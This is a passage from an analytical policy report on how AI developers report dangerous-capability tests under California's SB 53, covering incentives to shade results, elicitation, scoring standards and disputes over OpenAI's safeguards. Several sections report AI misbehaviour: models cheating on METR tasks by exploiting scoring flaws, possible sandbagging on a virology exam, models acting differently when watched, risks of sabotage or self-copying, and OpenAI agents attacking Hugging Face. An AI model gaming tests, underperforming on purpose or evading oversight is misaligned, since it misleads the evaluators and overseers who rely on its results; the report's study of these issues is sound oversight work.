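A developer can gain much less from shading its report when readers are stricter. In the example, the developer's highest possible acceptance rate is the initial chance of safety divided by the chance of safety readers require. If readers require 95%, that rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.95, or about 32%, barely more than the 30% a perfect test would yield.

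In the example, all harmless models pass the test, but so do some dangerous ones. A failed test is therefore convincing evidence that a model is dangerous, while a pass can be a mistake. Weak elicitation produces the same kind of error. If a developer sets too small a token budget for AISI's simulated network attack, it will pass all the harmless models and also some that could have finished the attack with more tokens. The developer can see that a smaller budget is more convenient even without knowing the exact error rate.

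Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that readers can see how the test works. Real readers often can't, which leaves them worse off than the readers in the example. SB 53, for instance, doesn't require the developer to publish the token budget. When the design is hidden, the developer is tempted to use a test that every model passes. Readers who realise this learn nothing from a pass and reject every model, so a developer with a good test would want to publish its design. Readers who take the pass at face value accept all 1,000 models. The gain from shading therefore depends on how trusting readers are.

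The example also assumes that the developer reports the result honestly and knew no more about the model than readers did when it chose the test. Either assumption could be wrong. A developer watches its model throughout training and can avoid tests it expects to go badly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the honesty assumption by letting the sender sometimes replace the official report with a message of its choice, without readers knowing when. Suppose readers in the AI example see a 20% chance that the developer would turn any result into a pass. For a pass to still persuade them, the official test can let through at most two sevenths of dangerous models, instead of three sevenths. If readers put the chance of tampering at 50%, even a perfect test fails to persuade them, because a reported pass implies only a 46% chance that the model is safe. A developer that wants readers to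 believe its good results therefore benefits from making tampering difficult.

### Selection and length

The developer also chooses which results to include in the summary. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's findings, and shows that the seller presents the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer therefore assumes that the missing findings are no better than the worst one he has seen. If a developer ran 20 tests and summarised five, readers should treat the other 15 as no more reassuring than the least reassuring of the five. But they can do this only if they know that the developer ran 20, and the law doesn't require it to disclose the number.

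The developer can also bury a finding in details. In *Complex Disclosure*, a second experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complex reports more than half the time and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. Some receivers may have been overconfident in their ability to interpret these reports.

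The length of a 200-page system card is weak evidence that the developer is trying to confuse readers. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, point out that company managers use complex disclosures to obscure matters in some cases and to inform investors in others. Dangerous-capability tests are complicated, and the details of elicitation take space to explain.

### What a developer risks

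A company that cares only about money will shade a report if

expected gain from shading > probability of detection × total cost of being caught

The easiest consequence to calculate is the fine, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. A developer with annualized revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so the maximum fine equals roughly 13 minutes of revenue. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is at most $100,000, or about 79 seconds of revenue.

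This comparison overstates the temptation, because the developer's older models keep selling while a new one is delayed. If the new model would add 5% to revenue, releasing it a day earlier is worth about $5.5 million before costs. That is still more than the maximum fine for one violation, so the fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. With a 10% chance of detection, deterrence would take a penalty of about $55 million, or the maximum fine for 55 violations.

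Even these figures apply only if shading breaks the law. If a developer runs a weak test that the good-faith exception may protect, its expected fine is close to zero, even if the maximum is high.

A heavier fine might help less than expected. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who owes buyers damages if he withholds an estimate of an asset's value. In this model, raising the damages or the chance of detection makes him disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. California's penalty doesn't compensate readers, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason not to assume that bigger penalties always produce more disclosure.

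Damage to a developer's reputation probably matters far more than the fine. Suppose being caught would cost the developer 1% of a year's revenue, or $400 million, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected loss is then $40 million, 400 times the expected fine. That is more than the developer would gain by releasing the model a day early, but only about what it would gain by releasing it a week early. On these invented figures, reputation deters a developer from shading a report to avoid a short delay but not a long one. The developer might also face lawsuits under other laws, from investors if the report misled them about the company's prospects, or from victims after a disaster.

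Employees can make shading more likely to be detected, because they can tell when a report leaves out a test they ran, which an outsider can't see from the report alone. SB 53 protects employees who report problems. Staff norms may also prevent shading, since a researcher can refuse to sign a verdict they think the evidence doesn't support. It is hard to judge how often this happens, because a successful refusal leaves no trace in the report. But employees who own shares in the company also gain from an early release, which may make them less willing to refuse or to report problems.

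### Making a model look safer

The obvious reason to understate a danger is that reporting it accurately costs money. A result above a capability threshold obliges the developer to add safeguards, which take time to build and may block legitimate requests. It may also delay the release while a rival goes ahead. Anthropic expressed concern about this kind of competitive pressure in its letter supporting SB 53, but the letter isn't evidence that any developer shaded a report for this reason.

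The best-documented case of a convenient choice is OpenAI's analysis of a test of GPT-4, a model it released in 2023. The test measured whether the model helped students and experts with five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to releasing it. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) reports that access to the model improved the experts' performance at all five stages and the students' at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests. Because one of several tests may look positive by luck, it applied a statistical correction that made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and it reported no statistically significant effect. Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, argues that the stages belong to a single task and that adding up the results shows a significant benefit for people with some expertise.

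Chan has a good point, since an attacker has to complete every stage and small gains at each one add up. But correcting for multiple tests is also normal scientific practice, and a cautious statistician could have chosen it without considering the company's interests. Chan himself warns that misleading claims need not be deliberate. The correction made OpenAI's result more reassuring, but the case doesn't show that OpenAI chose it for that reason.

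A developer could also improve its figures by changing the model. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that published report cards encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which made their results look better without improving care. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do badly on a well-known virology exam while keeping most of the underlying knowledge. Developers have an incentive to do this, but whether any has done so is speculation.

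### Making a model look more powerful, or its developer more careful

Developers also have reasons to exaggerate. Chan describes how OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on a general-knowledge exam, achieved by prompting the model to reason step by step. OpenAI compared this with other models' scores achieved without such prompting. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption disclosed the method for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had been tested differently. The announcement also included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for a competing model. The commercial motive is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

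These were ordinary performance tests, so applying the motive to dangerous capabilities takes a further inference. That inference is small in cybersecurity, because a model that finds unknown flaws in a browser is useful to the browser's maker as well as to criminals. A developer may benefit most from reporting an impressive score with a verdict of "below threshold", because the score attracts customers and the verdict lets it avoid safeguards. However, OpenAI questioned Astra's perfect score on known vulnerabilities, which a company interested only in advertising would have had little reason to do. This is some evidence against a general habit of boasting.

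A developer might also overstate a danger in order to appear responsible. Declaring that it cannot rule out a critical capability can suggest both that its model is extraordinary and that the company is careful. This motive is also inferred, and it is hard to distinguish from sincere caution because both lead to the same announcement. The declaration is more credible if the developer then restricts a profitable product than if it changes nothing about the release.

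Overstating danger makes a report less informative, even though it errs on the side of caution. In the first section's example, a model with an "above threshold" verdict from the strong test had a 69% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the developer also gives that verdict to a fifth of the 720 harmless models that passed. False alarms rise from 80 to 224, and the chance falls to 45%. Officials who respond to several false alarms may be slow to respond to a real one.

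Readers can correct for a bias if they know its direction, as they do when a job applicant describes their own strengths. With AI reports, the direction may differ between sections of the same report. A developer might overstate its model's hacking ability, which has paying customers, and understate the model's ability to help with pathogens, which has few.

### The test that nobody runs

The simplest way for a developer to avoid publishing an alarming result is to not run the test that might produce it. Dranove and Jin describe two theoretical papers, by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and by Shavell (1994), which show that mandatory disclosure can lead sellers to collect less information when collecting it is costly. They give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

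Suppose a developer is considering an additional test. It estimates an 80% chance of a clean result, which would be worth $5 million by reassuring customers, and a 20% chance of an alarming one, which would cost $50 million in safeguards and delay if it became public. If the developer may suppress bad results, the test has an expected value of $4 million. If it must publish whatever it finds, the expected value is minus $6 million, and a developer that cares only about these sums will not run the test. Requiring developers to publish every result can therefore leave both them and the public knowing less.

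Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis supports the same conclusion, because in it a sender gains from providing information only if the receiver would otherwise refuse what the sender wants. In California nobody has to approve a release, so a model goes on sale unless someone finds a reason to object. If customers and officials are already content, an informative test cannot make them more willing to accept the model, but it might make them less willing.

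Developers do have reasons to test anyway. They need to know what a model can do in order to build safeguards, sell it to cautious customers and avoid contributing to a disaster they might be liable for. In the example, these benefits would have to be worth more than $6 million to justify the test. The incentive not to test is theoretical and would be hard to document, since developers need not report a decision not to run a test.

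SB 53 limits this incentive only for tests that a developer has promised in its safety framework, and the developer can respond by promising fewer. It can also run the most worrying tests as exploratory research outside the framework. This lets researchers investigate a frightening possibility without committing the company to publish what they find, but it also lets the company leave out results it would rather not report. Even Illinois's auditors will have no list of the tests that a developer decided not to promise.

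## How informative are the published reports?

Readers of the published reports can usually learn which dangerous capabilities a developer tested and how the model scored. They seldom learn how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities, or which results would have changed the developer's conclusions. Several research groups have measured these gaps, but mostly in reports on models released before California's law took effect.

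### Scoring the reports

The most detailed measurement uses STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, the test's design and grading, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with humans, and the developer's interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

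In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report independently, and a third helped them settle disagreements. Counting partial credit, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. No test in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

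Each company did some things well that the others did not. A report that combined the best practices of all three would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part. None of the reports met the other seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what evidence would have overturned the verdict.

A count like this weights every criterion equally, so a developer gets as much credit for stating the number of questions as for describing its elicitation. But a report that met every criterion except the one on elicitation could still leave readers unable to tell how far to trust a "below threshold" verdict.

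The comparison has other limits. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the industry's average score was probably lower. The companies published them before STREAM existed, so they could not have aimed to satisfy it. All three scorers had helped write the standard, though they let the companies challenge the scores before finalizing them. STREAM covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), so it would not apply to the expert sessions behind Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2.

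Staufer and colleagues covered more reports in less detail. They scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators, dated October 2023 to February 2025, giving 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine items. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for the limits of the tests (1.30) and what the tests covered (1.25). They were lowest for the evaluators' access and resources, such as time and computing power (0.35), and the integrity of the process, such as who chose and paid the evaluators (0.15). Only 7 of the 20 reports had any information on access and resources, and none had any on when its results would stop applying, for instance after further training.

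Documents from the same company varied widely in thoroughness. Google DeepMind's four had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. The scale measures only disclosure, so a report gets full marks for the item on review if its writers state that nobody reviewed it and explain why.

The best-known index is broader still. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The 2025 average is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. The set of companies also changed. Some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published how much computing power and energy it used for training,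 but in 2025 it did not. It is unclear how much of the 17-point drop comes from such cases.

Only five of the index's 100 indicators are in its category for risks and their evaluation, so IBM's 95, the highest score in the index's history, depends mostly on other matters, such as training data, energy use and terms of service. The researchers' general findings are more useful here than the scores. Companies test their main models extensively but give outsiders limited insight into the methods and too little detail to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, the problem that made OpenAI distrust Astra's perfect score on known vulnerabilities.

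The index also partly measures how much effort a company put into taking part. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own accounts, and the researchers compiled those of the other six, including Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher on average. Anthropic nevertheless got credit for almost everything OpenAI got credit for, and for some things OpenAI did not.

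For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. One of the six domains, risk assessment, covers dangerous-capability tests, openness about elicitation, trials with human participants, and outside testing and review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and the other four failed. The experts judged the companies' practices as well as their reports, and each expert decided how to weigh the indicators. They had to assume that official documents were truthful, because the institute could not verify the companies' claims.

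Scores for the same company can differ widely. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three language models vote on how complete the public documentation of 50 models was, and xAI scored about 80%. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100. The two groups of researchers may have looked at different xAI models, but the scores probably differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks together make up only 10% of the score. A developer also gets full credit on a topic if public documents contain specific information about it, so a high score does not mean that the developer's tests were good. Reuel and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation cards, which flag missing information but include no grades, pass marks or rankings by completeness.

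### Strong scores and reassuring verdicts

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often published strong scores and declared the model safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3. It described the first as close to saturation, meaning that o3 had nearly reached the maximum score. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. Yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not explain why o3 had not already reached that point. In cybersecurity, one of its models solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. OpenAI said it ruled out danger because its models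 could not solve such exercises well enough, but it never specified how well they would have to do.

Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons. It published scores for many of the tests but mostly did not explain what the scores meant or which tests led to this judgment. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this is weak reassurance because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous.

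The companies may still have been right. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability tests measure what a model can do, which is not enough to establish the risk. A model can outscore virologists on an exam and still be of little use to a novice with no laboratory experience. But readers can judge that argument only if the developer explains why a high exam score would not translate into help in the laboratory. Without that explanation, they must decide whether to believe the score or the developer's reassuring conclusion.

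Developers could make such an argument testable by stating in advance which results would defeat it. They reasonably object that they weigh many kinds of evidence together, and that a fixed rule might force them into a conclusion nobody believes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* accepts this objection and asks developers to publish only an indicative set of results, open to later revision, that would suggest a higher risk than expected. According to the paper, OpenAI already sets such indicative thresholds internally, so publishing them would take little extra work.

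### How hard the developer tried

Stein-Perlman's second complaint was that the companies got lower performance from their models than others could. Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Sonnet on a set of AI research tasks and reported scores of 0.21 for the older version and 0.24 for the newer one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had previously reported 0.51 for the older version on the same tasks. If Anthropic's and METR's scores are comparable, changing the evaluator made ten times as much difference to the score as changing the model. Anthropic said they were not directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman objected that it did not explain the difference.

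Stein-Perlman's most striking example is from Meta. When other researchers repeated Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. He adds that the model still did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. Meta's conclusion was correct, but its tests could not support it, and Meta might well have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

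He calls these examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that elicitation can fail badly, but not how often. For most tests in these reports, readers could not tell whether the evaluators had used good prompts, given the model the right tools, or noticed that it was giving up too early.

OpenAI's report on o3 acknowledged that its evaluations were a lower bound on what the model could do. A lower bound on its own can't support a "below threshold" verdict. If a model scores 40 on a test and the danger mark is 60, its true ability could still be 70. To rule out danger, the developer has to give some reason to think that better elicitation would add fewer than 20 points. It could do this by showing that several methods gave similar scores, or that the score had stopped rising as the budget grew. STREAM asks developers for results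 under alternative conditions for much the same reason.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers who withhold such details because they are sensitive give them to an independent third party, which would then vouch for the work publicly. The value of this arrangement depends on how much access the third party gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A statement in a system card that an outside group tested the model therefore means little unless the developer also states what the group could see and for how long.

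### Scores that readers can't interpret

The Gemini 2.5 Pro report shows the effect of a missing baseline. Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, and readers could see modest progress. The STREAM comparison then added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. With this baseline, the same Gemini scores looked far more worrying.

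The comparison slightly favors Gemini because the human experts had to identify every correct answer to a question on the virology exam, while Gemini had to pick only one. A baseline is useful only if people and models took the same test, or if the developer explains how the tests differed.

The format of that exam also affected the report on o3. OpenAI used the easier version, in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, the organisation that designed the exam, later tested both models on the harder version, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Both models may have reached the highest score the easier version could usefully measure, so that it no longer distinguished between strong models. OpenAI did not conceal this, since it disclosed which version it had used and SecureBio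 published its recommendation only later. But a reader could not have known that the test might explain the tie.

Developers sometimes know that a test is no longer informative. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one group of biology tests was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, the company used the tests again for Claude 4, reported that its models were below the threshold, and did not repeat the warning. Someone who read only the Claude 4 report would have trusted the tests more than Anthropic itself had a few months earlier.

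Many scores also lack an uncertainty range, even though a range can change how a score should be interpreted. In AISI's simulated network attack, the older checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the older checkpoint's true success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, given nine successes in total. Mythos Preview may well have improved, but these twenty attempts do not establish it.

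To be informative, a score must also come from the model that people are using. Anthropic took biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only copy, so readers can't tell whether later training changed the model's ability. A model can also change after its release. *Silent Updates* (2026) rates providers on how well they disclose such changes. A low rating means that users can't be sure whether the published test results still apply. It doesn't show that the provider deceived anyone, because the ratings cover only what outsiders can verify.

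These problems are common in AI research. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found recurring complaints that outsiders could not repeat the tests, find and understand the results, or use them to hold developers to account. Careless habits could therefore plausibly explain many of the gaps, alongside the commercial motives for shading.

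### How the metric changes the message

Suppose that a model gets one attempt at each task in a test and completes 10% of them. Suppose also that every task is equally hard for it and that its attempts are independent. If it gets ten attempts per task, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 = 65%

A developer could truthfully report either figure. Readers can't work out the second from the first, because the tasks may not be equally hard. For example, if the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, further attempts don't raise its score.

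| Attempts per task | Tasks solved at least once, if each attempt at any task has a 10% chance | Tasks solved at least once, if the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 10% |

Someone who reads only that the model scored 10% on single attempts should therefore expect a ten-attempt score between 10% and 65%. The developer could narrow this range by publishing both scores or the results for each task.

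Which figure matters more depends on the threat. The many-attempts figure is a better guide to danger in cybersecurity than in biology. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so a model that succeeds once in ten tries is nearly as useful as one that succeeds every time, provided that failed attempts take little time or money and go unnoticed. A novice who gets ten different laboratory protocols from a model may not know which one is right, and trying each could take weeks.

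Developers have changed how many attempts they allow a model at each task. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it once in ten tries, because somebody could probably raise a 10% success rate easily. AI Lab Watch reports that by 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Google DeepMind had done the same and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. The new score would have led readers to think that the model could do most of this work, rather than that it failed at most of it.

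METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an even more extreme case. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Cheating includes, for example, exploiting a flaw in the scoring software instead of doing the task. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest.

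It isn't obvious which rule is best. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have completed the task honestly if no shortcut had existed. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving cheated attempts out avoids both errors only if those tasks were about as hard for the model as the others, but it may well have cheated more often when it was stuck.

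If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, the result would have looked precise and fairly reassuring. Because METR also published the alternatives, readers can see that the estimate depends more on the scoring rule than on anything else they know about the test. They are less certain than they would be with a single number, but their uncertainty is justified. The report is therefore harder to quote in a headline but more informative by the first section's definition.

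### Reports on what a model tends to do

Many system cards also contain an alignment assessment, which examines whether a model has harmful tendencies, such as deceiving its users, rather than dangerous abilities. Redwood Research, an AI-safety research organisation, argued in 2026 that these assessments are less reliable than developers suggest. There is a general reason to expect this. One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, as when Astra produced working attacks on a hardened browser, but good behaviour in a test shows only how the model acted in that test. A model that can tell it is being watched may act differently elsewhere.

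Evaluators rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, to spot bad intentions. This works only if the text reflects the reasoning that drives the model's behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) used five indicators to check what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about this in their latest system cards and research. It found the most notable disclosure in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reported how much monitoring improves when the monitor can read the chain of thought. No developer had previously reported this as part of a standard release.

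That figure helps readers decide how far to trust an assessment that relies on the chain of thought. It doesn't show whether the model behaves the same way outside the test. To show that, a developer would have to demonstrate that its assessment can detect a model known to misbehave, such as one that researchers trained to deceive. Readers would then have an estimate of how often the assessment catches deception, though only the kind the researchers thought of.

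### What has improved since 2025

Stein-Perlman's critique is more than a year old and concerns models several generations behind the current ones. The STREAM comparison said in October 2025 that reports already seemed to be becoming more detailed. The documents on Mythos 5.1 and Astra show that Anthropic and OpenAI have since dealt with some of the faults.

| Fault in the 2025 reports | What the 2026 documents contain |
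|---|---|
| Anthropic did not explain which tests had decided its biology verdict | For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the automated tests as necessary but insufficient and bases its CB-2 verdict on sessions with experts |
| OpenAI did not explain how its cyber results supported its verdict | OpenAI supports its "Critical" verdict on Astra with working attacks on hardened software |
| Developers relied on tests that no longer discriminated | OpenAI built a new set of vulnerabilities after Astra's perfect score; Anthropic plans to drop a DNA-design test that it doubts is meaningful |
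| Readers could not judge the elicitation | Anthropic gives the token budget and time limit for its RNA test, in enough detail for outside reviewers to question them |

The improvement in cyber verdicts is smaller than it looks. The verdict on Astra was that the model is dangerous, while the 2025 verdicts were that models were safe, and safety is much harder to show. Anthropic's "below CB-2" verdict is a better test of progress. Anthropic now gives its reasons, so readers can follow the argument, but they can't check its main premise because it rests on the opinions of a few experts.

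The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index offers similar evidence. Its experts credit OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Yet both companies received only a C+ for risk assessment, and one of the index's key findings is that some safety frameworks lack quantitative thresholds. A developer without such thresholds can still explain its verdict afterward, but readers can't compare the result with a threshold set in advance.

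These repairs also cover only two companies and a few tests. They do not show whether Google DeepMind now gives human baselines for its biology tests, or whether Anthropic describes elicitation for its other tests as fully as it does for the RNA test. To find out, someone would have to apply the same criteria to each test in the 2026 reports.

### Whether the law made a difference

No one appears to have published a scoring of developers' SB 53 reports against the Act's own requirements. Such a scoring might not reveal much, because the Act sets no standard for detail. A developer could meet every requirement with a few paragraphs that would fail most of STREAM's criteria.

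The available measurements can't show the law's effect either. Staufer and colleagues' sample ends in February 2025. The STREAM comparison and the 2025 transparency index both include o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which came out before the legislature passed SB 53. Because these two studies describe much the same generation of documents, their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had examined different ones.

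The Future of Life Institute's last two editions, from winter 2025 and summer 2026, come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Of the five American companies, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, OpenAI's fell from C+ to C, xAI's fell from D to F, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's did not change. Among the three Chinese companies, two grades fell and one stayed the same. If the law greatly improved the American companies' reports, the improvement does not show in these grades.

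But these grades are a poor measure of the law. The overall grade covers many things besides reports, including military contracts and whistleblower protection. The institute added two indicators and a new expert between the editions. It gave the experts a summary of SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as background, but did not ask them to grade compliance. A company could have written much better reports in 2026 and still received a lower grade because it weakened a commitment to pause development.

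Even if a careful comparison of the same companies' reports showed improvement, a researcher would still have to work out whether the cause was California's SB 53, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, the models' greater capabilities or public criticism like Stein-Perlman's. The European rules took effect in August 2025, only five months before SB 53. The models became much more capable between 2025 and 2026, which gave developers more dangerous results to explain.

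A better design would compare sections of the same system cards that the law treats differently. SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risks but has no comparable requirement for ordinary performance tests. If the sections on biological and cyber risks became more detailed after January 2026 and the sections on coding or mathematics did not, this would be weak evidence that the law had an effect, because growing public concern about those risks could have produced the same pattern.

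## What did the first disputes under California's law show?

By December 2026, no court had publicly ruled that a developer broke SB 53. The two most detailed allegations come from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, and both concern OpenAI. In February the group alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. In September it alleged that OpenAI had left risk ratings out of three reports. OpenAI disputes both allegations. In each case the group compared two documents that OpenAI had written, so an outsider can follow most of the argument without access to a model.

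### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. High is one level below "Critical", the rating OpenAI later gave Astra under the same framework. A model reaches High by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI released with this rating.

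OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High capability rating as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model was that capable. The company had set a pass mark on each of three cyber tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. In simulated networks, for instance, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

The Midas Project claimed that the High rating triggered safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had not put them in place, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). These safeguards protect against harmful actions by the model itself rather than by criminals who use it. A company that runs a skilled hacking model on its own network has to consider that the model might sabotage research or copy itself to an outside computer.

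OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note near the end of the system card. It wrote that it had recently realised the Preparedness Framework was ambiguously worded and could seem to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had treated the model as having High cyber capability, the only condition in the critics' reading, but believed the model lacked long-range autonomy.

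Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's case, cites two other commentators who reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's concession is more telling than these opinions, because the company accepted that an ordinary reader could have taken the framework to require the safeguards.

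Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption applies only if the model lacks long-range autonomy, and the company had no robust test for that. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that models complete by typing computer commands. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had shown no such autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work.

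The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it to test planning and recovery from errors.

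OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but in the same decision it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. Had it been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading of the framework.

OpenAI had some protection in place. For five months it had monitored models that its staff used internally, and it saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring checked the model's actions only after it had taken them, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be enough for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

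Someone who read the whole card lost little, because OpenAI disclosed the gap in its monitoring, its lack of a good autonomy test and its interpretation of the framework. Someone who read only the introduction learned that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards" and could easily have assumed this meant all the safeguards. People who had relied on the framework to predict how OpenAI would respond to a High rating lost more, because a reasonable prediction would have been wrong. They now have reason to wonder whether the framework's other promises also have unstated conditions.

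The Midas Project is therefore mainly alleging a broken commitment. The sentence in the introduction might also support a claim that OpenAI misled readers, but that claim would be weak because the same document explains the exception. The distinction could matter in court, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements and might not excuse a failure to follow a framework. But if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would find that OpenAI had followed its framework.

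The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. The attack involved experimental models that OpenAI was testing months later, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed those safeguards.

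### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the European code of practice. It covers four categories of risk and, for three of them, defines three tiers of increasing capability.

| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
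|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known attack methods | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help for a novice making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help |
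| Harmful manipulation | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
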